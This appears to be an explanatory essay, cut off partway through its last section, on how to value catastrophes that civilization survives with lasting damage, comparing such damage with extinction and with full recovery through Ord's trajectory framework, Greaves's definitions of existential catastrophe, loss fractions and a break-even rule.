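# Valuing catastrophes that civilization survives with lasting damage

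## What does it mean to survive a catastrophe and still lose part of the future?

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a substantial share of the world's population, or disrupts civilization on that scale, regardless of what follows. Humanity might survive such an event, rebuild its cities and technology, and still have a worse future than it would otherwise have had. Philosophers and risk researchers want to know how bad that outcome would be compared with extinction and with full recovery.

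A nuclear war that kills half of the people alive could lead to three different futures. In the first, cold and famine kill the survivors and human history ends. In the second, the survivors rebuild, and two centuries later population, science and political freedom are where they would have been without the war. History then continues as it would have, only later. In the third, the survivors rebuild just as quickly and grow just as rich, but the states that survived the war were the most brutal ones. Their ways of ruling, such as censorship and hereditary rank, become institutions that no later generation manages to remove. For decades after the war, someone counting people and power stations could not tell the second future from the third, even though only the second leads to a full recovery.

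### Trajectories and lasting damage

Those two worlds differ in their *trajectory*, which is how the value of civilization at each moment changes over its whole future. A trajectory can be drawn as a curve, with time along the bottom of the graph and how well things are going up the side. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* takes the value of the whole future to be the area under that curve. *Full recovery* is a return to the path civilization would have followed, apart from the delay and the deaths. *Lasting damage* is a loss in the future's value that remains after population and technology have come back.

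Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, drew three such curves for a world after a global catastrophe. In extinction, the line drops to zero. In what they call survival without recovery, humanity continues at a low level until the Sun makes Earth uninhabitable in roughly a billion years. In recovery, the line climbs back to where it was. The brutal states of the imagined war don't fit neatly into any of these, because the line climbs back but then stays somewhat below where it would have been without the war.

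If civilization would have been about equally valuable throughout a billion years, a permanent shortfall of 1% would lose as much value as removing ten million of those years, while a two-century delay would lose about two centuries' worth. Baum and Barrett add that even a delay could lose a great deal of value if civilization would otherwise have gone on to something far larger, such as settling space.

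Nobody choosing today knows which curve the world will follow, so these comparisons use *expected value*: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results. Baum and Barrett write the expected value of an action *a* as

EV(*a*) = Σ P(*c*) × V(*c*),

where *c* runs over the possible consequences and V(*c*) totals the value of a consequence across all places and times. They count a unit of value in the distant future the same as one today.

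As an example with invented numbers, suppose the future is worth 100 without the war and 0 if humanity dies out. Suppose also that the war brings a 5% chance of extinction, a 30% chance of lasting damage that leaves the future worth 80, and a 65% chance of full recovery, which counts as 100 if the delay is negligible. The expected value after the war is 0.30 × 80 + 0.65 × 100 = 89. Extinction accounts for 5 of the 11 points lost and lasting damage for 6, so an analysis that considered only extinction would miss more than half of the loss.

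### Death tolls and long-term losses

An *existential catastrophe* is extinction, or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, a forum post that sorts out these terms, shows why this is different from a global catastrophe with more deaths. The post borrows a loose definition of global catastrophe from Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, under which 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage clearly qualify and 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars clearly do not. Many events, including the imagined war with full recovery, could meet that definition and leave the long-term future almost unchanged.

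Conversely, a society could lose most of its future without a spike in deaths, and without anyone at the time recognizing a catastrophe. Ord calls one such case a "desired dystopia", a bad and inescapable state that most people at the time favor. His examples include a world that locks in a single fundamentalist religion, and one where people replace themselves with machines that turn out to feel nothing.

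Confusing the two measures has led to disputes. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the difference between a war that kills everyone and one that kills 99% is far greater than the difference between the 99% war and peace. Baum and Barrett object that this assumes the surviving 1% would soon recover with no long-term loss. If they did not, the long-term loss from the 99% war could be nearly as great as that from extinction. They make a similar complaint about Bostrom, who played down the 1918 influenza and the two world wars because they barely show on a graph of world population. They argue that he should instead compare the world after each event with the world that would have existed without it. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't establish that the wars or the influenza left a permanent mark, which is a question for historical evidence.

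American law has no separate category for catastrophes that civilization survives with lasting damage. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, as quoted in Pielke's *Global Existential Risks*, limits "existential risk" to human extinction. A RAND report written in response to the act (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) also separates existential risk, meaning extinction, from global catastrophic risk, which covers serious harm or a setback to civilization worldwide. Under these definitions, a permanent world dictatorship would at most count as a global catastrophic risk, in the same category as disasters from which everyone recovers.

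### Three kinds of effect

The vocabulary of trajectories owes much to Beckstead's doctoral thesis in philosophy, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), which separates three kinds of benefit from doing good. Curing a child's blindness has *proximate benefits*, the fairly predictable good it does in the near term. It may also *speed up development*, because the child grows up to be more productive, the economy grows a little faster and some innovations arrive a little sooner. The world then moves along the same path more quickly. The third kind, a *trajectory change*, alters the path itself.

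Harms divide the same way. The deaths in the imagined war are proximate harms, and the two lost centuries are a slowdown. Only extinction and the entrenched brutality change the trajectory. Beckstead treats an existential catastrophe as an extreme trajectory change, but he also counts changes as small as the loss of a well-loved species of dolphin.

The distinction between speeding up and changing course depends on what would have happened anyway. Beckstead points out that if Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later, so the main long-run effect was to make electric light available sooner. The US Constitution is an example of changing course, because the particular group of men who wrote it could easily have written something else, and it became hard to amend once it was in force.

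Beckstead grants that we should usually assume later generations could repair whatever went wrong. But if their values have shifted, they may not see a problem, and an entrenched standard may be too hard to replace. Beckstead also concedes that many trajectory changes are impossible to foresee. For example, nobody could have predicted the long influence of the life of Jesus.

A shift must therefore pass three tests before it counts as a trajectory change: it has to last, it has to matter, and it must not have been coming anyway. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, turned these tests into a formula. Take some feature of the world that an event brings about or prolongs. Let *T* be how long the feature lasts given the event, Δ*T* the extra time due to the event, and Δ*V* the change in value due to it. Then:

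- significance = Δ*V* / Δ*T*, the average value per unit of extra time
- persistence = *T*
- contingency = Δ*T* / *T*, the share of the duration that depends on the event

Δ*V* is the product of significance, persistence and contingency. Suppose that after the war a system of hereditary rank lasts 40 centuries and does 2 units of harm per century, and that without the war the same system would have lasted 10 centuries. Significance is −2, persistence is 40 and contingency is 30/40, so the war's contribution is −60. If the system would have lasted 40 centuries even without the war, contingency and the war's contribution would both be zero, however harmful the system was.

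The formula fits best when an event mainly changes how long something lasts. MacAskill and his co-authors offer another version for events that make an existing institution harsher without prolonging it. In that version, contingency is the share of the feature's total value that depends on the event. When the outcome is uncertain, one can use expected durations and expected values instead of known ones.

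Writers use "trajectory change" in different senses. In *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, a message to Ord, MacAskill uses the term only for changes in the average value of the future and classes changes in the future's length separately, as survival. Here the term has Beckstead's wider sense, which includes extinction.

### Where lasting damage falls among Bostrom's classes

Some lasting damage is bad enough to be an existential catastrophe in its own right. Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* divides existential catastrophes into four classes according to whether humanity reaches *technological maturity*, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

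| Class | What happens | A version of the imagined war |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | Famine kills the survivors |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Survivors farm at subsistence level until Earth becomes uninhabitable |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a form that is dismal and beyond repair | The brutal states master every technology and rule forever |
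| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them | Society recovers fully, flourishes, then falls to a tyranny it cannot remove |

A society that rebuilds under terrible values fits most naturally in the category of flawed realization. Permanent stagnation covers societies that never fully rebuild, including those that level off for good or collapse repeatedly.

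All four of Bostrom's classes require a drastic loss, but much of the lasting damage a catastrophe could cause would be milder. The postwar states might be only somewhat more authoritarian and somewhat less curious than their predecessors, forever. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of damage about this size, a strong world government that lowers the value of civilization by 5% at every future time. Such a loss fits none of the four classes, and Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that one should maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, gives it no weight.

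Newer classifications can have the same gap. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats existential catastrophe as several possible endpoints and separates recoverable catastrophe from irreversible collapse, permanent human disempowerment and extinction. This improves on a single scale of damage, but it has no separate category for a world that regains its wealth and self-government and stays 5% worse.

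People disagree about how much of its value the future must lose for the loss to count as drastic. In the forum thread *How likely do you think it is that the overall value of the future will be drastically less than it could have been*, one commenter expected most people to use the word only if the future keeps 10% of its expected value or less, which is a loss of at least 90%. The same commenter took another participant to mean a loss of at least 10%. Someone else in the thread found it odd not to call a 40% loss drastic. Ord leaves the threshold vague but requires that very little of the potential remain. No fact about the world settles where the threshold belongs, but this hardly matters for scoring, because the size of a loss doesn't depend on what it is called.

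### Value lost and expected value lost

The harder problem is deciding what kind of loss to measure. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) began with the simplest definition, human extinction, and found three problems with it. Humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, so only *premature* extinction can be the catastrophe. The end of *Homo sapiens* also need not be a disaster if successors with comparable intelligence and sentience carry on. Most importantly, the definition leaves out events that seem about as bad, such as a climate shift that permanently reduces the number of people Earth can support.

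Greaves therefore uses extinction as a benchmark and asks which events destroy a large fraction of the value that extinction would destroy. "Destroy" can be read in two ways. On the *ex post* reading, an event is an existential catastrophe if it in fact causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's value. On the *ex ante* reading, the event must remove a large fraction of the future's *expected* value.

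Her central example is a totalitarian regime that takes over the world with the help of AI and looks permanent. An observer writing a year later would call this an existential catastrophe. On the ex post reading, the observer can't be sure, because the regime might fall after fifty years, in which case no existential catastrophe took place. On the ex ante reading, the takeover was an existential catastrophe even if the regime later falls.

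In a sharper version, which Greaves calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", the regime will very probably last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance of overthrowing it. If, to use invented numbers, the future is worth 100 without the regime, 5 under it and 0 with extinction, the takeover reduces the expected value from 100 to 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 5.95, a loss of about 94%. Greaves uses the case to argue against defining humanity's potential as the best future still possible. Under that definition, humanity's potential has hardly fallen, because the regime could still be overthrown, and that is plainly wrong.

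A decision-maker needs the ex ante version because decisions come before outcomes. Two regimes might look equally bad at first, though one has a 99% chance of lasting forever and the other a 20% chance. If both fall within a generation, the long-term value lost is about the same, but a government deciding beforehand how much to spend on preventing each would still be foolish to treat them alike. The ex post version is compatible with such reasoning, since Greaves notes that one can still speak of the probability that a takeover will prove to be an existential catastrophe, and try to reduce it. But that probability leaves out damage that falls short of the threshold. A planner who counts only existential catastrophes would assign zero loss to an even chance of permanently losing 20% of the future, although the expected loss is 10%.

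The ex post reading also gives odd results for trivial acts. Helping someone across the road slightly changes who meets whom and which children are born, and a century later one of those children might found a permanent tyranny. The help would then count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this strange rather than absurd, since nobody could have foreseen it and nobody would spend money to prevent it.

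Her formal definition compares two drops in expected value. Event *C* is an existential catastrophe if

E[*V*] − E[*V* if *C*] > α × (E[*V*] − E[*V* if *X*]),

where *X* is the immediate but painless extinction of humanity and α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% for α and thinks 50% would also be reasonable. The left side is the expected value lost if the event happens, and the bracket on the right is what extinction would cost. Dividing the first by the second gives the event's *loss fraction*, the expected share of the future's value that it destroys, from 0 for no long-term loss to 1 for extinction. The loss fraction needs no threshold, so it can register a 5% loss as easily as a 95% one.

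The word "if" in the formula can be read in a way that gives the wrong result, as Greaves shows with a case called "Secret lock-in". A dictatorship has taken over the world, and only its inner circle knows that its technology makes it impossible to remove. Everyone else reasonably hopes for liberation. Then the public finds out. If "if *C*" means "given the news that *C*", the discovery itself looks like an existential catastrophe because people's estimate of the future's value collapses, even though it was the takeover that did the damage. Greaves prefers to ask what the world would be like if the event were to happen, with the past held fixed, which philosophers call counterfactual imaging. Exposing the secret would not cause the lock-in, so on this reading it does not make the future worse.

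If a survey after the imagined war showed that the survivors' children had lost all interest in free speech, that would be terrible news, but the loss should be counted as part of the war's damage. The date from which the probabilities are taken also matters. Once everyone knows that a catastrophe has happened, their probabilities already include it, so supposing it again changes nothing. One solution Greaves offers is to use the probabilities from before the event.

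She would also require the loss to be permanent. Otherwise, the definition could include a case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of tortured people this century and life then returns to normal. In practice, researchers worry about cases in which the whole later future is worse than it would otherwise have been.

### The assumption that the future is worth having

Using extinction as the benchmark assumes that extinction would be very bad, and therefore that the future as a whole has positive expected value. According to an essay from the Sentience Institute, putting the reduction of extinction risk first likewise depends on assuming that human survival and expansion into space have a highly positive expected value.

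Greaves adopts the assumption for simplicity and lists reasons why some people reject it. It follows quite naturally from the view that an outcome is as good as the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives. It is less secure on "person-affecting" views, some of which imply that there is no harm in people never coming to exist. Philosophers who give preventing suffering strong priority over happiness may also doubt it, as may those who think humans do more harm to other animals than their own lives are worth.

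Greaves's formula works only if the expected future is worth more than extinction. If the two are worth the same, the bracket in the formula is zero and the loss fraction has no meaning. If the expected future is worth less, extinction counts as a gain. Greaves points out that people who hold such views may still regard a permanent tyranny as a catastrophe. However, they need another benchmark to say how large a catastrophe it is. For some of them, the worst outcome of the imagined war would be the one in which the brutal states endure, because it would involve the most suffering for the longest time.

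## How can lasting damage be measured against extinction and full recovery?

To find a catastrophe's loss fraction, we must convert descriptions such as "recovery took two centuries" or "the new states were slightly more brutal" into shares of the future's value. Ord's framework for trajectories does this for a few simple kinds of change. Accounting for the chances of non-recovery and later extinction then gives a loss fraction for the whole catastrophe.

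### Height, duration and area

Ord writes *v*(*t*) for the value of humanity at time *t*, in units of value per year. Time runs from the present, when the value is *v*₀, to the end of humanity's future at time *τ* (the Greek letter tau), when it is *vτ*. Because the clock starts at zero, *τ* is also how long the future lasts. If *v̄* is the average of *v*(*t*) over that time, the total value of the future is

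*V* = ∫ *v*(*t*) d*t* = *v̄* × *τ*,

where the integral runs from 0 to *τ*. This is the area under the curve, or average height times length. A future can be worth more because it lasts longer or because its average year is better, and the two multiply. What counts as value depends on one's ethics. For a classical utilitarian, *v*(*t*) is all the happiness that exists at a moment minus all the suffering. Other people might include equality, knowledge or works of art.

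The scale also needs a zero point, and Ord's curve drops to zero at extinction. Greaves measures value relative to extinction, which also sets extinction at zero but doesn't assume that value has a natural zero. This measure leaves out the pleasures of aliens whom humanity never affects, because those would exist either way, but it includes humanity's effects on other animals.

Ord deals with uncertainty about the curve's shape by studying changes whose effect on total value depends on a few numbers, such as *v̄* and *τ*, and hardly at all on the curve's individual rises and dips. He mostly describes improvements, but each has a damaging opposite.

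### Four kinds of damage

A *delay* shifts the rest of the curve to a later date, while a *slow-down* stretches it over a longer period. If the imagined nuclear war ruined scientific institutions for good, progress that would have taken 1,000 years might take 1,010, and progress that would have taken 10,000 might take 10,100. The gap grows as long as the slower pace lasts. If a later generation returns to the old pace, the gap stops growing and becomes a fixed delay.

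Ord uses the word *loss* for a drop in value that is the same size at every future time. The term "fixed loss" avoids confusion with the everyday word. If firestorms destroyed the only copies of some great paintings, and art has value for as long as it exists, the world would be poorer by the same amount every year, however large civilization became. A *diminution* reduces value by the same proportion at every future time. If censorship and hereditary rank made every life 2% worse, for example, the damage per year would grow with the population.

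In the table, *d* is the delay in years, *k* is the extra time each stage takes in a slow-down (0.01 in the example), *a* is the fixed loss per year, and *x* is the proportion a diminution removes. A minus sign means the future gains value.

| Damage | Value lost if humanity's end date is fixed | Value lost if the end date moves too | Grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | (*vτ* − *v*₀) × *d* | −*v*₀ × *d* | Height |
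| Slow-down | (*vτ* − *v̄*) × *k* × *τ* | −*v̄* × *k* × *τ* | Height and duration |
| Fixed loss | *a* × *τ* | Not applicable | Duration |
| Diminution | *x* × *v̄* × *τ* | Not applicable | Height and duration |

The last two rows follow directly from the picture. A fixed loss removes a strip of height *a* and length *τ*, and a diminution removes a share *x* of the whole area. A slow-down with a fixed end date pushes the last part of the curve past the end, in effect replacing *k* × *τ* years at the final level with the same number of years at the average level. If civilization levelled off long before the end, these levels are nearly equal and the slow-down removes almost no value.

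### Full recovery as a delay

In this framework, a catastrophe followed by full recovery is a delay. Ord, in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, compares advancing progress by a year to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better. A delay is like playing an early track twice. If the listener has to leave at a set time, they miss the last track because of the repeat. If they have time for the whole album, they hear every track plus the repeat.

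The end date is fixed if humanity lasts until some outside event, such as the Sun burning out. A delay of *d* years then replaces *d* years at the final level with *d* years at the present level, which lowers total value by (*vτ* − *v*₀) × *d*. But humanity's end might come from something internal, such as a dangerous invention or an accumulation of bureaucracy, and a delay may then postpone the end as well. If it does, the delay adds *d* years at the present level without shortening the rest of the future, so total value rises by *v*₀ × *d*.

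Nobody knows whether the end date is fixed, but a delay can be bad on balance even if a fixed date is unlikely. If *p* is the probability that the end date is fixed, the expected loss from a delay is (*p* × *vτ* − *v*₀) × *d*. If final years are worth ten times as much as present ones, a delay is a net loss in expectation whenever *p* is above 10%. Ord makes the same point in reverse, as a possible defence of advancing progress.

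These results assume that the extra years are as good as the present, which Ord considers the most natural assumption. After a nuclear war they would be much worse. If their average value is *u*, then *u* replaces *v*₀, and the losses become (*vτ* − *u*) × *d* with a fixed end date and −*u* × *d* with a moving one. So full recovery counts as a slight gain only if the years of death and rebuilding are, on average, better than nothing. Even then the result is not an argument for starting a war, because Ord's framework measures only value and leaves out rights and moral rules that nobody may break.

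The bigger worry about a delay is that humanity could go extinct during it. Ord cites fossil evidence that the natural risk of human extinction is below 1 in 1,000 per century. If technology would eventually have removed that risk, a 1,000-year delay exposes humanity to it for ten more centuries, which lowers the chance of survival by up to about 1%. Human-made risks could be much higher. An analyst should count this added extinction risk separately from the harm from the delay itself.

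Postponing the settlement of space seems to matter less. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, cite Ord's estimate that, because the universe is expanding, each year of delay in spreading between galaxies makes about one part in five billion of the reachable universe permanently unreachable. A 1,000-year delay would lose about one part in five million. That is an enormous loss in absolute terms, as Baum and Barrett suggested, but a tiny share of the reachable universe.

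A delay is as serious as a lasting reduction in value if value grows exponentially until the very end. With growth of 1% a year, a civilization set back by a century would, at every later moment, have about 37% of the value it would otherwise have had. Ord doubts that value could keep growing exponentially for so long. Spreading through space at a limited speed would suggest that value grows with the cube of time, which is far slower in the long run.

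### Diminution and the chance of survival

Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving near-term risks, and its future is worth *V* if it does. The expected value is 0.80 × *V*. Lasting damage that makes this future 2% less valuable reduces the expected value to 0.80 × 0.98 × *V*, or 0.784 × *V*. A fall in the chance of survival from 80% to 78.4% has the same effect. Reducing the future's value by some proportion therefore lowers expected value as much as reducing the chance of survival by the same proportion.

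The 2% diminution is a proportion of the expected future, whereas risk estimates are usually given in percentage points. The diminution is as bad as an extra 1.6 percentage points of extinction risk if the chance of survival is 80%, but only one extra point if the chance is 50%, because there is less expected future to damage.

Ord uses the same equivalence for improvements. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, so it is worth as much as making every future moment 1.25% better. His calculation covers existential risk in general and treats the future after an existential catastrophe as worth zero. If a tenth of the value remained, preventing the catastrophe would be worth about a tenth less, which hardly changes the comparison. Permanence is a harder condition to meet because a reduction in the future's value, unlike extinction,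 might be reversed, and it counts in full only if it never is.

A disaster that looks recoverable could still do lasting damage through its effect on population. Alexandrie and Eden score catastrophes by the number of people who will ever live, using the same scale from 0 (humanity soon dies out) to 1 (no catastrophe). They find that whether population would return to its old path after a non-extinction disaster depends on why people have children.

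In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. Survivors of a disaster have more land and income each, so they have more children until the population fully recovers. In a second model, social norms fix family size, so if half of the people die, the population stays at half of what it would have been.

The third is the Barro–Becker model, which economists commonly use for modern birth rates. In it, parents weigh children against consumption. When a disaster kills workers and leaves machines intact, wages rise. Higher income makes children more affordable, but parents lose more pay for the time they spend raising them. In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration, population partly recovers from disasters that kill less than about 13% of people, while larger disasters reduce the long-run population by a greater share than they initially killed.

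A nuclear war would destroy factories and cities as well as people. If it destroyed half of each, every survivor would have as much capital as before, so wages and decisions about children would not change. Economic models of this kind imply that the population would be permanently 50% smaller. For someone who thinks value rises in proportion to the number of good lives, that is a 50% loss of value.

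The 50% result assumes that today's pattern of fertility decisions holds indefinitely, so it should not be taken as a forecast. Alexandrie and Eden point out that technology could transform reproduction or bring back binding limits on resources. They also set aside the effect of population size on technological progress. But their result does show that full recovery needs a mechanism beyond the survival of some people.

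### A worked comparison

Suppose humanity has a million years ahead, and the value of a year rises quickly from 1 unit today to 10 and stays there. The average is close to 10, so the future is worth about 10 million units.

A 1,000-year delay with a fixed end date replaces a thousand years worth 10 units each with a thousand worth 1 each, a loss of 9,000 units, or 0.09% of the total. If the years of rebuilding were worth nothing, the loss would rise only to 0.1%. If the end date also moved 1,000 years later, a delay at today's level would add 1,000 units, a gain of 0.01%. A 2% diminution would remove 200,000 units, about 22 times the loss from the delay with a fixed end date, and extinction would remove all 10 million.

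The comparison depends heavily on how long the future lasts. If humanity had only 10,000 years ahead, the total would be 100,000 units and the same delay would remove 9% of it, while the diminution would still remove 2%. The two are equally bad for a future of 45,000 years, so someone who expects civilization to end sooner than that should worry more about the speed of recovery than about a permanent 2% loss. Over a billion years, the delay would remove less than one part in a million.

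If a catastrophe removes a fixed amount of value each year, the share lost depends on how much value the future would otherwise have. Losing 0.2 units a year is a 2% loss in a future that would average 10 units a year, but a 0.02% loss in one that would average 1,000.

### From single changes to a loss fraction

A real catastrophe could end in any of these ways. A simple loss fraction can combine the possibilities with three numbers:

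- *R*, the chance that civilization recovers its population and technology
- *S*, the relative chance of surviving later risks, which is the chance after recovery divided by the chance without the catastrophe
- *Q*, the relative value of the future if humanity does survive those risks, again compared with the future it would have had without the catastrophe

Multiplying them gives the share of the future's expected value that remains, so

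loss fraction = 1 − (*R* × *S* × *Q*).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the war leaves a 95% chance of recovery. A recovered world is 2% less likely than before to survive later risks, and if it survives, its future is worth 3% less. The share that remains is 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97, or about 0.903, so the loss fraction is about 9.7%. The three shortfalls add up to 10%, but the combined loss is slightly smaller because a civilization that has died out can't also suffer from worse institutions.

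The last two factors closely resemble those in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), which approximates the expected value of the future as Surviving × Flourishing. Surviving is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that loss. *S* and *Q* compare similar quantities with and without the catastrophe.

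Some of the formula's omissions are easy to correct. It assigns no value to a civilization that never recovers. If such a civilization kept a tenth of the future's value, the loss fraction in the example would fall from 9.7% to 9.2%. The formula also leaves out the delay. Including the 0.09% loss from the million-year example would raise the loss fraction to only about 9.8%.

*S* and *Q* can also be greater than 1. A terrible war might frighten governments into controlling their weapons, which would make later extinction less likely. Beckstead considers such "warning shots" in *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), a blog post for the charity evaluator GiveWell, and doubts that they outweigh the harm. He argues that people tend to learn lessons about the particular danger that hurt them. The 1918 influenza is often cited in arguments for better defences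 against disease, but it did much less to raise concern about nuclear weapons. *Q* is negative if the surviving civilization is worse than none, which makes the loss fraction greater than 1.

### Counting later extinction once

It is easy to count later extinction twice, most simply by forgetting that *S* is a relative chance. If humanity had an 80% chance of surviving later risks without the war and has a 78.4% chance after it, then *S* is 0.784/0.8, or 0.98. Entering 0.784 in the formula would give a loss fraction of almost 28%, because it would count dangers that existed anyway as damage from the war.

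GiveWell describes a "risky stall", in which a catastrophe halts scientific progress for a long time and another disaster wipes out humanity before progress resumes. An analyst could count this as a failed recovery, which lowers *R*, or as a later extinction, which lowers *S*, but counting it as both would overstate the loss. One way to avoid double counting is to put every extinction before recovery under *R* and estimate *S* only for worlds that have recovered.

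The same mistake can happen when someone adds the expected loss from nuclear war to a separate forecast of extinction from engineered pandemics. The pandemic forecast may already include extinctions that happen because an earlier war left the world weak or hostile. If the war has a 10% probability and the factors above are right, these extinctions account for a loss of about 0.2% of the future's expected value, which the sum would include twice. One remedy is to count them only in the pandemic forecast by setting *S* to 1 in the war's loss fraction, which lowers the fraction to just under 8%. This works better for adding up total risk. Keeping *S* at 0.98 and removing them from the pandemic forecast works better for deciding how much effort to put into preventing the war, because peace would also prevent the extinctions that the war leads to.

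### The break-even rule

Let *p* be the probability of a survivable catastrophe with loss fraction *L*, and let *e* be the probability of an extinction event. Their expected losses are *p* × *L* × *V* and *e* × *V*. The value of the future cancels, so the two are equal when

*L* = *e* / *p*.

If a survivable catastrophe is ten times as likely as extinction, the two have the same expected loss when the loss fraction *L* is 10%. For example, a 10% chance of losing a tenth of the future's value and a 1% chance of losing all of it both reduce its expected value by 1%. If the survivable catastrophe is a hundred times as likely, a loss fraction of 1% is enough to match extinction. This rule doesn't require knowing how large or long the future will be, except insofar as those things affect *L*.

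The rule formalizes an argument that Beckstead makes in words. He compares catastrophes that kill hundreds of millions of people with events that kill everyone. He thought the first kind was much more probable for every risk he knew of, except possibly advanced AI. He also thought recovery from the first kind was significantly more likely than not, but far from certain. Multiplying these probabilities, he guessed that both kinds of event pose roughly the same total threat to humanity's long-term potential.

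Beckstead's guess is reasonable for nuclear war if extinction is a hundred times less likely than a war that kills hundreds of millions, because the guess then requires a loss fraction of only 1%, which isn't very pessimistic. It is harder to defend for a risk where extinction is half as likely as a survivable disaster, because the loss fraction would have to be 50%, so survivors would on average keep only half of the future's value.

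Even when two kinds of catastrophe account for equal total losses, an extra dollar may do more good preventing one than the other. In a comment on the post, Carl Shulman agrees that the totals are often comparable but points out that institutions may have neglected the most extreme cases. He gives the thin scientific literature on nuclear winter as an example. Beckstead replies that when he examined the main risks, he found the survivable versions about as neglected as the extinction-level ones.

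Alexandrie and Eden derive a formula for the value of extra spending, assuming that governments already divide their money in the way that best protects people alive today. An additional donor who cares about all generations then does the most good where the long-run loss is large compared with the immediate death toll. The formula divides the loss fraction by the share of the present population that would die. This gives 1 for extinction (1 divided by 1) and 0.2 for a war that kills half of humanity and has a loss fraction of 10% (0.1 divided by 0.5). Under their assumption, extra spending on preventing the war would do a fifth as much long-term good as the same spending on preventing extinction, even if the war were ten times as likely, which would make the expected long-run losses equal. Real governments probably don't spend so consistently, so the actual ratio may differ from a fifth.

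### How much depends on the assumptions

Ord's use of the area under a curve to represent the value of the future makes sense only if value adds up across time, so that the worth of one century doesn't depend on what happens in another. Many ethical views meet this condition, including the view that total welfare is what matters, some person-affecting views, and views on which extra people at a given time add less and less value. The condition fails if what matters is the average welfare of everyone who will ever live, or if extra people matter less the more people have already lived.

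The loss fraction and the break-even rule still work under this objection, because they require probabilities and a value for each possible future as a whole, without dividing that value among centuries. The formulas that convert a delay or a 2% annual shortfall into a share of the total fail. For example, on a view that limits how much value extra lives can add, a 2% smaller population in a vast future might reduce total value by far less than 2%.

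Ord also counts value equally whenever it occurs, whereas economists usually discount later benefits. This choice can reverse the ranking of outcomes. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the million-year future at 10 units a year is worth about 1,000 units. If recovery is delayed by 1,000 years, with only 1 unit a year until then, the total falls to about 100 units, a loss of 90%. A 2% diminution still loses only 2%. Full recovery after a long delay would then be almost as bad as extinction, because at that rate anything more than a few centuries away hardly counts.

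Ord defends a zero discount rate for value itself. Economists have good reason to discount money, he argues, because later generations will probably be richer and an extra dollar will help them less. That reason doesn't apply when we are already adding up welfare. He also cites experiments suggesting that people care little about when a benefit comes if it goes to others. The chance that humanity won't be around to enjoy the future matters, but the probability of survival already accounts for it.

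Without discounting, the total can become infinite. Ord avoids this by assuming that every possible future ends at some point, though he admits this may not be enough once probabilities are considered. If the chance of lasting until year *t* falls only in proportion to 1/*t*, the expected duration is infinite even though each possible duration is finite. A loss fraction would then be one infinite quantity divided by another, which has no definite value.

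Ord derived his approximations for small changes, such as shifting history by a year or less, but a nuclear war could delay it by centuries. The formulas for diminution, fixed loss and the probability of survival are exact for changes of any size. The results for delays and slow-downs are also exact when the end date moves with the curve, as long as the delay formula uses *u*, the actual average value of the extra years, instead of *v*₀.

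With a fixed end date, the formulas for delay and slow-down treat the last stretch of the curve as flat. This causes little error in the million-year example, where the value of a year stays at 10 almost throughout. If value instead climbed steadily from 1 to 19 over the million years, the average would still be 10, but the delay formula would give a loss of 1.8 million units for a delay of 100,000 years. The final 100,000 years would average 18.1 units rather than 19, so the true loss would be 1.71 million, or 17% of the future's value, and the formula would be about 5% too high. Replacing *vτ* with the average value of the years that a delay or slow-down pushes past the end date makes both formulas exact.

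## Can damage short of an existential catastrophe matter as much as extinction?

By the break-even rule, a permanent loss of 5% of the future's value is as serious as extinction if it is twenty times as likely. But many people who care about the long-term future have worked only on preventing existential catastrophes. Their main reason comes from Bostrom, who wrote in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that minimizing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who want the greatest total happiness. He gives much the same advice to anyone acting out of impartial concern in his rule of thumb, Maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

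Bostrom argues that if the future could be large enough to be astronomically valuable, our actions matter mostly through their effects on it. Since some actions can reduce existential risk by more than a negligible amount, he concludes that effects on existential risk should largely decide what we do.

Beckstead objected in 2013 that the last step of Bostrom's argument doesn't follow. If the future is vast, making it permanently 1% better is also vastly important. He granted that preventing extinction would do more good than making the future a millionth better, but the smaller improvement may still be the better one to work on if it is easier or more neglected. He concluded that Bostrom's argument supports good trajectory changes of every kind.

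Bostrom replied that many bad trajectory changes already count as existential catastrophes, including getting permanently stuck in a radically worse state. He also warned that removing content from a principle can make it more likely to be correct, until all that is left is advice to do what is best. *Beyond Existential Risk*, published by Forethought, quotes him as saying that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide sharply into "very good ones and very bad ones". If they vary continuously, a more complicated calculation is needed. So whether Maxipok is a good rule depends on which futures are likely.

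### Existential impact and trajectory impact

William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, who wrote *Beyond Existential Risk*, begin by splitting an action's effect on the future in two. They compare the action, *x*, with a baseline, *b*, in which someone simply wastes the time or money. The gain in expected value is

(*Px* − *Pb*) × *Kb* + *Px* × (*Kx* − *Kb*),

where

- *Px* is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if someone takes the action
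- *Pb* is the same probability under the baseline
- *Kx* is the expected value of the future if someone takes the action and no existential catastrophe happens
- *Kb* is the same expected value under the baseline

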